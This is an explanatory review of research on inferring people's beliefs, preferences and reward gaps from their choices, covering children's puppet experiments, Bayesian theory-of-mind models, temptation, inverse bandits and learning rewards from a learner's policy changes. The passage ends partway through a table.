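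An experimenter showed children a strong puppet that lifted a box easily and a weak one that managed it only on the third try. She then offered each puppet a chance to lift a second box to see what was underneath. In the first experiment, both declined, and 36 of 48 four- and five-year-olds said the strong puppet had already known what was there. In the second, both lifted the box, and 32 of another 48 said the weak puppet was the one that really wanted to know.

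The first result is less convincing on its own, because young children may think that strong people know more in general. In a control without any offer to lift the second box, 16 of 24 children still said that the strong puppet already knew what was under it, which was not significantly different from the proportion in the main experiment. The evidence for the second result is stronger. Only 10 of 24 children in its control said that the weak puppet wanted to know, and the difference from the main experiment was narrowly significant.

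Aboody and colleagues therefore compared the two explanations across all four groups. Assuming that children answer as an explanation predicts 75% of the time, the results are about 111 times more probable if children reason about costs than if they use a rule that links strength with knowledge. Allowing for uncertainty about the 75% figure reduces this ratio to about 20. The younger children may still have used the simpler rule when they had no other information to use. In both controls, ten of the twelve four-year-olds chose the strong puppet, while the five-year-olds showed no reliable preference.

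Adults make a similar inference in *From information-seeking actions (and their costs)* (Aboody and Jara-Ettinger, 2020). They watch an explorer decide whether to collect a map before searching, then use the decision and the effort of getting the map to judge what the explorer knows and expects to learn. The effort matters because an explorer who doesn't know the way may skip a map that is too far away, and one who knows the way may still pick up a map that is close.

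These studies suggest how a careful observer could interpret a newcomer's first long walk to the harbour café. Under the basic formula, the walk shows that she expects the café to be better than the bakery by enough to justify the extra distance. If the observer also counts the value of finding out what the café is like, her expected enjoyment and her curiosity only need to justify the distance together, and one visit can't show how much each contributed. If she has already been there many times, curiosity is a less likely explanation, and the walk is better evidence that she likes the food.

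The experiments do not show that children separate enjoyment from curiosity in this way. The children heard that something special was under the box, and they learned from the question that a puppet either knew or wanted to know what it was. Aboody and colleagues note that without such prompts, children might not think about knowledge and might instead assume that a puppet lifted the box for fun.

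### Are these judgements correct?

A model that reproduces people's judgements may also reproduce their mistakes. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues compare the naïve utility calculus to intuitive physics, which gets the laws of motion wrong but is good enough for everyday life. They argue that people understand one another more often than not, so the naïve utility calculus must be roughly right about ordinary actions. They also acknowledge that it resembles utility theory, which fails to predict people's behaviour in many important economic situations.

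The puppet experiments can't show how accurate the theory is, because a puppet has no real taste in fruit and the "correct" answer is whatever the theory implies. The same is true of the character that crosses the map. Researchers have also relied on agreement with human judgement to evaluate other models, such as one of a student looking for a food truck. Testing whether an inferred preference is correct requires a real person and independent evidence of what that person likes.

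*The naïve utility calculus* suggests some ways everyday judgement might go wrong. People may assume that they know all the costs of an action, or that those costs are the same for others as for themselves. When someone fails to help, observers may think the person didn't care, when in fact the person meant to help but planned badly. Neighbours might decide that a newcomer dislikes the harbour café when she stays away because the walk hurts her knee.

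Stable choices can also be misleading evidence of knowledge. In the example with two fruits, a person who knows both never switches, and a newcomer stays with the first fruit half the time. If someone picks a rambutan, tastes it and then picks another rambutan, the odds that they knew the fruits beforehand rise from even to 2 to 1. Choosing more rambutans after that adds no evidence of prior knowledge, because a newcomer who liked the first one will keep choosing them too. The puppets made at most two choices each, too few to show whether children or adults would wrongly count every repeat as new evidence.

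## How can an observer infer beliefs and preferences together?

The children in the puppet experiments knew that one puppet was ignorant. But an observer who sees a newcomer walk to the harbour café on a day it is closed may have to work out both what she wanted and what she expected to find.

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) presents a computational model of this ability that infers beliefs and desires together. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) compares a model of this kind with people's judgements.

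### The missing Mexican truck

In the 2017 study, a hungry student leaves his office to buy lunch from a Korean, a Lebanese or a Mexican food truck. The campus has two parking spots, and either may be empty. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building and finds the Lebanese truck. Then he goes back to the Korean truck.

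People who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best, although the scene has no Mexican truck. He would have stopped at the first truck if he liked Korean food best, or stayed at the second if he liked Lebanese food best. He was probably hoping to find the Mexican truck.

How much he must prefer Mexican food depends on how likely he thought the truck was to be there. Suppose he gave it a probability p, and looking costs him two units of utility. (To keep the sum simple, ignore the walk back.) If the truck is there, he gains the difference d between a Mexican lunch and a Korean one. If it isn't, he can still eat Korean food. Looking is therefore worthwhile only if

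p × d > 2

If p was 0.5, the difference must be more than 4. If p was only 0.1, it must be more than 20.

The walk is exploration, but the model includes no separate reward for learning. Looking is valuable because the student can choose his lunch afterward. Baker and colleagues note that if the building had a window near his office, their model would sometimes predict that he goes to look through it first. The model does not cover people who want to find something out for its own sake.

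### Running the model forwards and backwards

In the model, the student first sees whatever is in his line of sight. He then uses Bayes' rule to update his belief, which is a probability for each possible arrangement of the trucks. Finally, he plans. Each truck has a fixed utility for him, and each step subtracts a small amount of utility. He follows Boltzmann choice, using the utility he expects given his current belief.

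The observer knows neither the student's initial belief nor his utilities. For each possible combination of the two, the observer runs the three steps forwards and calculates how probable the student's path would be. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each combination. For a single action, Baker and colleagues write this as

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

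The percept is what the student sees. The last term is the observer's prior, and the other three correspond to planning, updating and seeing.

Suppose the observer considers only two values of p and two values of d, and thinks all four combinations equally likely at first. With β at 1, the student's decision to look changes the probabilities as follows:

| Chance he gave the Mexican truck (p) | How much better he likes Mexican food (d) | Expected gain from looking | Chance that he looks | Observer's probability after he looks |
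|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | −1.5 | 18% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.5 | 62% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 62% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 10.5 | over 99% | 41% |

The observer is now 67% sure that the student has the stronger preference. That confidence rises to 77% if the student says he had thought the truck was unlikely to be there (p = 0.1), and falls to 62% if he says he had thought the chance was even. The observer has to infer belief and desire together because new evidence about the student's belief changes the conclusion about his desire.

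For a longer path, the observer can keep a running score for each combination. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes a version that starts with the prior probability of each combination of goal and initial situation, then multiplies it by the probability of each new action.

The number of possible situations grows quickly with the number of objects. Ten objects that could each be in any of five places have almost ten million possible arrangements. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) represents a belief as separate probabilities for each object's location, which takes only fifty numbers here.

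### How closely the model matches people

Baker and colleagues showed 16 people 73 short animations of the student. After each one, people rated how much he liked each truck and what he had initially believed about the far parking spot. The researchers compared the average ratings with the predictions of the full model and three simpler ones:

| Model | Correlation with ratings of desire | Correlation with ratings of belief |
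|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Cues from the student's movements, with no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Leaving out false beliefs also made the predictions of desire worse. The movement cues matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model did, but only after the researchers fitted five weights to those ratings.

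Averaging the animations within seven basic types, such as "looks and comes back", raised the full model's correlations to 0.97 for desires and 0.91 for beliefs. The result for desires comes mainly from differences between the types. Within a type, the model's predictions were almost unrelated to the small variations in people's ratings of desire.

The model's inferences and the participants' were also uncertain in the same cases. If the student looked around the building, found an empty spot and came back, both left open whether he had hoped for Mexican or Lebanese food. In the original story, he sees the Lebanese truck and walks back, which rules out Lebanese.

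In a second experiment, 176 people knew that the student liked Afghan food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, but could not see where the three food carts were. They also knew that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. In one case, he looked at the north spot, went on to the west spot and returned to the north one to eat. Most people worked out that the Burmese cart was in the north and that the Afghan cart was in the west and closed. The model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the best of the simpler models.

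Baker and colleagues suggest that people plan efficiently when they walk towards food, so human observers may be right to assume efficient planning in that setting. They also suggest that observers may wrongly assume it in settings where people plan badly.

### Temptation and the closed noodle shop

Someone who ends up with a lunch they did not set out for may have had a false belief or given in to temptation. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a model that allows for both. In the model, the person updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and follows Boltzmann choice, which the paper calls softmax. The person may also discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where a higher discount rate k means a more impatient person.

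Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 6 and a vegetarian lunch is worth 10. At the start of the walk, the doughnut shop is four steps away and the vegetarian café is six. The doughnut counts for 6/5, or 1.2, and the lunch for 10/7, or 1.43, so the person sets off for the café. The shortest route passes the door of the doughnut shop. There, the doughnut counts for 6 and the lunch, still two steps away, for 10/3, or 3.33, so the person buys a doughnut.

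A Naive planner does not foresee this change of mind and takes the shortest route. A Sophisticated planner foresees it and may take a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. The observer therefore has five unknowns to infer: the person's belief, their utilities, their type (Naive, Sophisticated or not discounting at all), their discount rate and the noise in their choices. Evans and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to all five together:

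P(belief, utilities, type, k, noise | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, utilities, type, k, noise) × P(belief, utilities, type, k, noise)

In one example, a person takes the longer route to the vegetarian café and passes a noodle shop that is closed. She may have been avoiding the doughnuts on the shorter route, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. If she was confident that it was open, a strong liking for noodles best explains her route under the model. If she thought it was closed, her route is no evidence of whether she likes noodles, because noodles could not have influenced her decision.

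Evans and colleagues compared the model with people's judgements in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw either the short walk that ended at the doughnut shop or the long walk to the café. They knew that the walker was familiar with all the restaurants, and they had seen two earlier trips that suggested the walker preferred the café. They then rated four explanations for the walk. The highest-rated explanation for the short walk was that the walker gave in to temptation, and for the long walk it was that the walker was avoiding temptation.

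The second experiment left out the earlier trips and any description of what the walker knew. In their own words, 31 people explained the short route and 40 explained the long one. False beliefs and simple preferences were now more popular explanations than temptation. For each route, the three most plausible kinds of explanation were the same under the model as they were for people.

Evans and colleagues argue that temptation is less plausible here because it explains the behavior only for a narrow range of utilities. In the example above, the lunch has to be worth more than 8.4 for the person to set out for it, but less than 18 for them to choose the doughnut at the door.

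In the third experiment, 50 people saw a walker choose a doughnut shop twice and the vegetarian café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the participants agreed. A model that leaves out temptation infers a preference for doughnuts. With only 50 people, 54% is too close to half to show that most people would choose the café. But if the participants had just counted choices, nearly all of them would have said doughnuts. The match between 54% and 0.59 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because 54% is a share of people and 0.59 is a degree of confidence.

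More data may not settle what a person prefers if their discounting does not shrink a reward by the same proportion at each step. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that, in general, even complete knowledge of such a person's behaviour does not reveal enough about the reward function to identify the best policy.

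One difficulty is that "best" becomes ambiguous. In one example, buying a gym membership has a utility of −1, exercising −16 and the later benefits 30. With a discount rate k of 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 before the purchase, so the person buys the membership. Afterwards, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they don't exercise.

### Strong desire or strong belief?

In the food-truck table, a student who thinks the Mexican truck unlikely but loves Mexican food is exactly as likely to look as one who thinks it fairly likely but has a milder preference, because only the product of p and d affects the decision. An observer who saw the student face the same choice a hundred times, with the same belief each time, could estimate the product accurately but would still not know p or d.

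*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* gives a general form of this trade-off. If an observer divides the utility of every outcome in one state of the world by some factor, multiplies the probability of that state by the same factor, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one, the person's predicted choices stay the same.

Suppose a woman thinks sun and rain are equally likely. Compared with lunch at the bakery, lunch on the harbour terrace is worth 6 more to her in the sun and 2 less in the rain, so the terrace is better by 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 on average. Suppose instead that she gives sun a probability of 0.75, and that everything matters a third as much to her when it is sunny. The terrace is then worth 2 more in the sun and 2 less in the rain, so it is better by 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1 on average. The average difference between any two of her options is halved in the same way, so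 she ranks them as before. If β is also twice as large, she makes the same errors equally often.

The second description requires her utilities to depend on the weather in a particular way, and an observer can rule it out by assuming that they don't depend on the weather. Baker and colleagues in effect make the same kind of assumption about the student, because they give each truck the same utility for him wherever it is parked. The assumption is plausible for food trucks, but the student's choices do not establish it.

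### What can separate them

The simplest remedy is to watch the person when they are certain about their environment. Suppose that on another day the student can see both the Korean and the Mexican truck, and he will walk six extra units for Mexican food but not ten. Then d is between 6 and 10. If he walks two extra units to look round the building on a day when he can't see the far spot, he must have thought there was more than a one in five chance of finding the Mexican truck.

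Economists have studied the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two fields and counts the unknowns. With ten situations and three actions, a person's choice probabilities provide 20 independent numbers. By the paper's count, the discount factor, the rewards and the beliefs about what each action leads to contain 321 unknowns, so an observer needs more than the choices to infer them all.

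An observer can often infer both by making an assumption about beliefs. One such assumption is rational expectations, under which people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which the observer can estimate separately. If the observer also knows the discount factor and the reward of one "anchor" action in every situation, such as staying at home, the choice probabilities determine all the other rewards. If the observer assumes the wrong reward for the anchor action, the model can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly but give wrong predictions for a new environment.

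Rational expectations is a particularly bad assumption for a learner, and an observer can make it without noticing. Rawat and Rust point out that "model-free" methods, which use records of what happened after each action instead of modelling beliefs, implicitly assume that people expected what tends to happen. Suppose a newcomer keeps walking to the harbour café on Mondays because she thinks it is open. The records show that her walks end at a locked door, so a model-free method would have to explain them by some reward for walking there.

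Sometimes the observer knows the rewards and can infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that gave the server a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some further restrictions, the researchers could estimate how players believed serve direction affected their chances.

Changing what people know can also help. Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, proves that an observer can separate beliefs from utilities that depend on the state of the world by comparing choices under two information conditions, one strictly more informative than the other. Suppose the woman at the harbour sometimes gets a perfect weather forecast, and her beliefs are right on average. If she thinks sun has a probability of 0.75, the forecast should predict sun on three days out of four. If it predicts sun on only half the days, the observer can reject that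 description of her.

A model's success at inferring beliefs and desires may be due to the test setting rather than the behaviour it observes. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) infers from movement paths what an agent wants to do, which places it believes are available and where it is going. The paper explains that it can check these inferences because the true mental states are known in its controlled setting, and does not argue that behaviour alone identifies them.

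### Mistaken beliefs about what actions do

The student was wrong about where a truck was. People can also be wrong about the effects of their actions, like a driver who brakes too late on an icy road. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer such beliefs and people's rewards in two stages. The observer first watches people perform tasks with known rewards and infers what they think their actions do. The observer then uses those beliefs to infer unknown rewards in new tasks.

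If someone presses "left" whenever they have to reach the top of a screen, they probably believe that "left" moves them up. If they later press "left" with no assigned target, the observer can infer that they want to go up, while an observer who assumed their beliefs were correct would infer that they want to go left. Observing one known task is not enough, because the person's key presses would also fit a belief that every key leads straight to that task's target. Observing tasks with different targets helps rule this out.

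Reddy and colleagues simulated a user on a 49-square grid who had scrambled beliefs about what the four direction keys did. A standard method that assumed correct beliefs failed to learn the user's rewards, but it succeeded when given the beliefs inferred in the first stage. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. They connect this result to a more general proof that behaviour alone cannot separate people's rewards from how they make decisions.

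They also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity. The method inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. A computer assistant then worked out where each player expected the craft to go next and chose the thrust that would take it there. With this help, players made significantly more successful landings and crashed less.

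Nobody could check the inferred beliefs directly, because the players' true beliefs were unknown. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have helped players who understood the physics but reacted slowly.

Reddy and colleagues assume that people's beliefs about what their actions do are no longer changing. They consider this reasonable for people who have practised but still find the controls difficult. A beginner's beliefs may change with every round, so early and late rounds may reflect different beliefs.

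In the food-truck model, the student's beliefs change only about where the trucks are. He already knows how much he likes each kind of food. A newcomer who has never tried the harbour café has a belief about how much she will like its food, and each lunch there changes that belief. Rawat and Rust note that a model of such learning must treat the person's current beliefs about the rewards as part of the situation and update them after each choice.

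## Can the order of a learner's choices reveal how much each option is worth?

If a learner gives up on a terrible café sooner than on a fairly good one, her early choices may show how much worse each café is than her favourite. Guo and colleagues ask whether an observer can estimate these differences from her choices. In their inverse bandit problem, the observer sees one sequence of choices and none of the rewards, but knows the rule by which the learner chooses.

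In a long record of choices, it is easier to rank the options than to estimate the gaps between their average rewards. An observer can't infer the overall level of the rewards from the choices, so Guo and colleagues tell the observer the average reward of the best option, but not which option it is. The observer can still estimate the gaps without that number.

### When the learner drops an option for good

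The simplest case is a rule called successive elimination. The learner tries each remaining option once, compares their averages, and repeats. It drops an option for good once that option's average is at least two "confidence widths" below the highest average. The width allows for luck in the results so far, and after n tries it equals the UCB bonus:

C(n) = √(2 log T / n)

Here T is again the total number of choices. The remaining options all have the same width because the learner has tried them equally often.

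Suppose T is 10,000, each lunch is worth between 0 and 1, and the learner drops café B after 400 visits. The learner had kept B after 399 visits, so B's average was then less than 2 × C(399) = 0.4297 below the highest average. After 400 visits, it was at least 2 × C(400) = 0.4292 below. One more lunch at each café can change the difference by at most 2/400, or 0.005, so the difference was between 0.429 and 0.435 when the learner dropped B. The observer can work this out without seeing any rewards.

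Guo and colleagues therefore estimate the gap as 2 × C(n), where n is the number of times the learner tried the option before dropping it. The estimate halves when n quadruples. If the learner had tried B 1,600 times before dropping it, the estimate would be 0.21.

### When the learner keeps going back

A learner who follows UCB never drops an option for good, but its switches between options are informative. When it chooses café B over café A, B's average plus its bonus must be at least as high as A's. When it next returns to A, A's total must be at least as high as B's. A's average and bonus have not changed in the meantime, and B's have changed only slightly, so the two totals must have been nearly equal. Rearranging gives

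average of A − average of B ≈ C(tries of B) − C(tries of A)

Guo and colleagues apply this at the last recorded switch from each inferior option to the best one, which they take to be the option the learner chose most often.

Suppose a learner plans 10,000 lunches and the observer watches the first 2,100, which end with a switch from B to A. The learner has been to B 100 times and to A 2,000 times. The widths are C(100) = 0.429 and C(2,000) = 0.096, so the estimated gap is about 0.33.

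If that is right, the learner should have visited B about 130 times after the 10,000 lunches. The widths would then be 0.376 and 0.043, and the estimate would still be 0.33. Under Boltzmann choice with β = 1, however, the inferred difference would grow from 3.0 to 4.3.

### How accurate the estimates can be

Both methods recover the difference between the learner's averages, which depend partly on luck. If each lunch is worth either 0 or 1, the average of 100 lunches at B has a standard error of up to 0.05. The true gap in the UCB example could easily be 0.28 or 0.38. Guo and colleagues show that this luck accounts for most of the error. In their proof, they also have to address the bias that arises when learners stop trying an option after bad results.

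Guo and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. Their proof covers any problem in which each option gives a reward of 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 is between 1/4 and 3/4. They pick an inferior option, which the learner tries n times on average, and construct a second problem in which only that option's probability is different, by about 0.31/√n. If n is 100, the two probabilities might be 0.50 and 0.53, which are too close to tell apart reliably from a hundred results. Any method must then have an average error of at least 1/(16√n), or about 0.006, in one of the two problems. The bound holds even if the observer sees every reward.

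Guo and colleagues prove that the average error of their estimators is at most a constant times √(log(n√K) / n), where K is the number of options. This matches the lower bound except for the constant and the logarithm, so an observer who sees only the choices can do nearly as well as one who sees the rewards and averages them. The error shrinks towards zero as the record gets longer, because n keeps growing. The gaps can therefore be identified from a single learner's choices, but not from any number of perfect choices.

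But the guarantee requires a long record. Under ordinary UCB, T has to be at least 64 × log T times the sum of 1/gap² over the inferior options. For the newcomer with three cafés, whose gaps were 0.2 and 0.5, that sum is 25 + 4 = 29. She would need about 18,200 lunches, which would take fifty years at one a day. The estimates may be useful well before then, but the theory is better suited to programs that make thousands of choices.

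### Better estimates cost the learner more

Each time the learner visits a worse café, the observer's estimate improves and the learner loses some reward. With two cafés, the regret is the gap multiplied by the number of visits to the worse one. The observer's error is therefore roughly proportional to √(gap / regret), so halving the error takes about four times the regret.

Guo and colleagues study versions of both rules with a setting, α, that makes the learner explore more. These versions replace log T in the width with (T^α − 1)/α, which approaches log T as α approaches zero. When T is 10,000 and α is 0.25, the new term is 36, while log T is 9.2. The learner then visits the worse café about four times as often, and the observer's error is about half as large.

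An efficient learner is less informative because it makes so few mistakes. Over T choices, the number of times it tries a bad option grows only with log T, so the lower bound on the error falls only as fast as 1/√log T, as Petriconi and colleagues note. Halving that bound would mean extending a record of 10,000 choices to about 10¹⁶.

### Exploration that reveals nothing

Some learners explore a lot and still give the observer no information about the gaps between options. A learner following the explore-then-commit rule chooses at random for about T^(2/3) rounds, then sticks with the option that had the best average. With 1,000 lunches and two cafés, it visits each café about fifty times at random, then eats the remaining 900 lunches at whichever did better. The observer sees the same pattern whether the gap between the cafés is 0.3 or 0.5.

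This is a no-regret learner, but its results affect only its final commitment. That choice shows which café looked better but not by how much. Guo and colleagues conclude that an observer can estimate rewards only if the learner's exploration depends on how large the gaps between rewards are. An observer has the same problem with a person who decides in advance to try every café ten times.

### Are the counts enough?

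Guo and colleagues also consider an observer who knows that the learner is efficient but not which rule it follows. Under many efficient rules, the number of times n that the learner tries a worse option is roughly proportional to log T / gap². Guo and colleagues show that if the observer therefore estimates every gap as c × √(log T / n), with the same constant c, the error does not shrink as the record grows, because the correct constant can vary.

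Suppose a learner tries the worse of two options 400 times in 10,000 rounds. Under successive elimination, the estimated gap is 0.43. Under UCB, if the last switch comes near the end, the estimate is C(400) − C(9,600), or about 0.17.

The estimator for successive elimination itself uses only the count, so an observer who knows the rule can sometimes ignore the order of the choices. Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, proves a result that implies the same for the version of Thompson sampling that draws from normal distributions. In a long record, the number of tries of each worse option settles near

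n = 2σ² log T / gap²

where σ is the standard deviation of a single reward. An observer who knows σ can solve this for the gap. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) describes similarly predictable counts for UCB.

Han also shows how much this depends on the exact rule. If the learner draws from a different kind of distribution, the number of times it tries the worse options can grow as slowly as one likes, so the same count could correspond to a very different gap. If two options are equally good, the share of choices each receives stays random however long the record is, so a learner might make 70% of its visits to one of two identical cafés.

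Guo and colleagues point out that an observer who knows the form of the UCB or successive elimination rule, but not the constant in the width, can still estimate the gaps up to a scaling factor that is the same for every option. The observer could then say that one café's gap is twice another's, which is often enough for a comparison.

### Simulations, batteries and genes

Guo and colleagues first tested their estimators on simulated learners choosing between two options, worth 1 and 0.5 on average. The records contained 500 to 5,000 choices, and α was either 0.15 or 0.25. The learner that explored more had higher regret, and the observer estimated its rewards more accurately. The mean squared error, plotted against regret, fell on the same line for both settings, with ten times the regret corresponding to about a tenth of the squared error. Most of these records were shorter than the guarantee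 requires, so the predicted relationship seems to hold beyond the cases the proof covers.

In a simulation with four options, the error was largest for the worst option, which the learner tried least often. But if the number of tries, n, is proportional to 1/gap² and the error to 1/√n, then the error is proportional to the gap, so the observer knows each gap to within about the same percentage.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether their method could recover information from records of experiments. Engineers searching for the best battery-charging protocol may test many, and the record of their choices could show how good the other protocols were without repeating the tests. The researchers modelled battery lifetime under 20 protocols, using real measurements and physical simulations. At high temperatures, the average lifetimes ranged from 573 to 1,208 cycles. They then ran a UCB learner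 on this model and estimated the lifetimes from its choices alone. The estimates improved as the record grew.

Another comparison used four protocols at two temperatures. One protocol had a similar lifetime at both, but its gap was smaller at the lower temperature, where the protocols differed less. The learner tried it more often at that temperature, and the observer estimated its lifetime more accurately.

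In another test, each option was a gene, and its reward was based on a study of which fruit-fly genes affect how the influenza virus replicates. The error for one gene hardly changed as the researchers increased the number of options from 100 to 400. This fits the upper bound, in which the number of options appears only inside the logarithm.

These tests used realistic values, but every learner was a program that followed exactly the rule the observer assumed. They show that the estimators work when their assumptions hold, but not what happens when a scientist overrides the program or a person chooses by some other rule.

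### Options that share features

A learner choosing among thousands of films can't try each one many times. *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Guha, James and colleagues, 2024) studies learners who assume that an option's reward is a weighted sum of its features. Such a learner revises its estimates for all films after watching one, so the observer can't treat each film separately.

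The learner works in phases. At the end of each phase, it drops every option that seems worse than the best one by more than a threshold, then halves the threshold. An option that survives until the last phase and then drops out must be worse than the best one by an amount close to the known threshold. The observer picks several such options with very different features and finds the feature weights that best fit their estimated rewards. This requires seeing which options remain in each phase as well as the learner's choices.

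Guha and colleagues tested the method on simulated viewers whose tastes came from a database of film ratings. With two features, the error in the observer's weights was 29% of the size of the true weights, compared with 0.4% for the learner, who saw the rewards. With eight features, the error was 50% for the observer and 46% for the learner. The gap narrowed mainly because the learner became much less accurate.

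An observer who only needs to know what to choose may do better to ignore the learner's early choices. *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards* (Kong, Zhang and Shen, 2026) studies learners who face a different set of options each time. The observer discards the learner's early choices and imitates the later ones. The paper proves that the expected loss from following this imitation shrinks at about the same rate as for a learner who sees the rewards, provided the learner's later choices are right more than half the time in every situation. The method finds a good policy but does not aim to recover the sizes of the rewards. Other work on inverse contextual bandits, including some on medical data, reconstructs how the learner's behaviour changed.

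### Learners who choose at random

Under UCB and successive elimination, the learner's past results determine its next choice, apart from ties. The derivations above depend on this, because it means each choice proves that one number was at least as large as another. Thompson sampling is randomized and sometimes chooses an option with a lower estimated value, so a single choice doesn't prove this. Guo and colleagues leave randomized rules for future work, but consider them crucial because people are known to choose partly at random.

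Petriconi and colleagues address this by working from the probabilities of the choices. They study a family of rules that closely approximate Thompson sampling, in which

P(option) = v((believed value − κ) / uncertainty)

The function v is known and always increasing, and κ makes the probabilities sum to one. The uncertainty depends on how often the learner has tried the option and on the learner's starting assumptions, but not on the rewards. The observer has to know those starting assumptions.

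Suppose v is the cumulative normal distribution and the learner has an 84% chance of choosing café A and a 16% chance of choosing café B. The inputs to v must be about 1 for A and −1 for B. If the uncertainties are 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, the learner believes that A is worth κ + 0.1 and B is worth κ − 0.2. The unknown κ cancels out when we subtract, so the learner believes A is worth 0.3 more than B.

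This is the gap as the learner currently sees it. The estimate becomes unstable once the learner chooses one option almost every time. With the same uncertainties, a 99% chance of choosing A implies a gap of 0.70, while a 99.9% chance implies 0.93. An observer would need to see many choices to tell those two probabilities apart.

Even early on, an observer can't tell from a single choice how likely the learner was to make it. Petriconi and colleagues suggest watching learners who update their beliefs only between batches of choices, so that the observer can count how often each option is chosen within a batch. Their simulations used batches of 500 to 2,000 choices. Batches that large are feasible for a program that assigns web visitors to different versions of a page, but not for a person choosing lunch, who learns something from every meal.

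### What this means for people

Guo and colleagues argue that assuming a known rule is reasonable in designed experiments, where UCB is a standard choice. But nobody knows what rule a newcomer to a town uses to choose her lunch. If she followed win-stay-lose-shift, her next choice would show whether she liked her last meal, but her choices in the first month would show nothing about the food if she had planned them all in advance.

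An observer who doesn't know the rule may also confuse a person's patience with the quality of the options. An impatient person may drop a fairly good café after four visits, while a patient one may give a poor café sixteen. The observer can still compare two cafés that the same person gave up on, if she was equally patient with both. Under successive elimination, a café she dropped after four visits has about twice the gap of one she dropped after sixteen, even if the observer doesn't know the width constant. With so few visits, though, one or two unlucky meals could account for the difference.

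## Can rewards be read from how a learner's behaviour improves?

In a bandit, an observer can estimate the gaps from one sequence of choices among a few options. But in most tasks, an action also changes the situation the learner faces next. A driver practising on a new circuit makes thousands of small decisions, and her learning appears as a gradual change in her whole policy. An observer who watches her at several stages of practice can compare her policies and look for a reward function that would explain the changes between them.

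Jacq, Geist and colleagues introduced this version of the problem in *Learning from a Learner* (2019). In their example, Alice learns a Japanese board game by playing against her grandfather while Bob, who speaks no Japanese, watches. Alice's mistakes and corrections can show Bob what to avoid as well as what to do. If he works out the aim of the game, he may eventually play better than either Alice or her grandfather.

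### From two policies to a reward

Jacq and colleagues assume that the learner gets a bonus for keeping its choices random, on top of the ordinary rewards. In each situation, the bonus is α times the entropy of the learner's policy. Entropy is 0 if the learner always takes the same action and log 2 (about 0.69) if it chooses evenly between two actions.

Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in situation s and then following the old policy, π₁. It includes the immediate reward and all later rewards and bonuses, which the discount factor γ makes smaller the further away they are. The learner works out these values and switches to a new policy, π₂, which is Boltzmann choice with β equal to 1/α. Taking logarithms of its probabilities gives

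α log π₂(a|s) = Q(s, a) + f(s)

where π₂(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and f(s) is the same for every action there. The new policy's probabilities therefore reveal the old policy's values, apart from f(s).

To get from values to rewards, the observer has to subtract what the learner expected to gain later. By definition,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′) − α log π₁(a′|s′)]

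where s′ is the next situation, a′ is an action that the old policy picks there, and E is the average over both. Putting α log π₂ in place of Q and solving for the reward gives

r̄(s, a) = α log π₂(a|s) + αγ E[KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) in s′]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π₁/π₂) over actions drawn from the old policy. It is zero if the two policies are the same in that situation, and it grows as they differ more.

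The result r̄ differs from the true reward by f(s) − γ E[f(s′)]. Jacq and colleagues prove that a difference of this form, known as shaping, does not change the best policy.

Suppose there is only one situation, γ is 0 and α is 1. A newcomer who used to choose evenly between two cafés now chooses one 73% of the time and the other 27%. The divergence term disappears, so the difference in reward is log(73/27), or about 1. Her old policy doesn't affect this result, and an observer who treated her as a noisy optimizer with β = 1 would get the same answer.

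The old policy matters when one choice leads to another. Suppose she is at the station and can eat there, for a reward of 0, or walk to the harbour, for −1. At the harbour she can have fish, worth 2, or soup, worth 0. Let α and γ both be 1, and suppose she starts by choosing at random in both places. The value of walking is −1 (the walk) + 1 (the average harbour lunch) + 0.69 (the randomness bonus there) = 0.69. Under her new policy, she walks to the harbour 67% of the time and, once there, picks fish 88% of the time.

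From these two policies, the formula gives −1.10 for the station café, 0.03 for the walk, −0.13 for fish and −2.13 for soup. The single numbers are not the true rewards, but the comparisons between whole outings are correct:

| Outing | True reward, compared with eating at the station | Estimate from both policies | Estimate from the new policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk and have fish | +1 | +1 | +0.57 |
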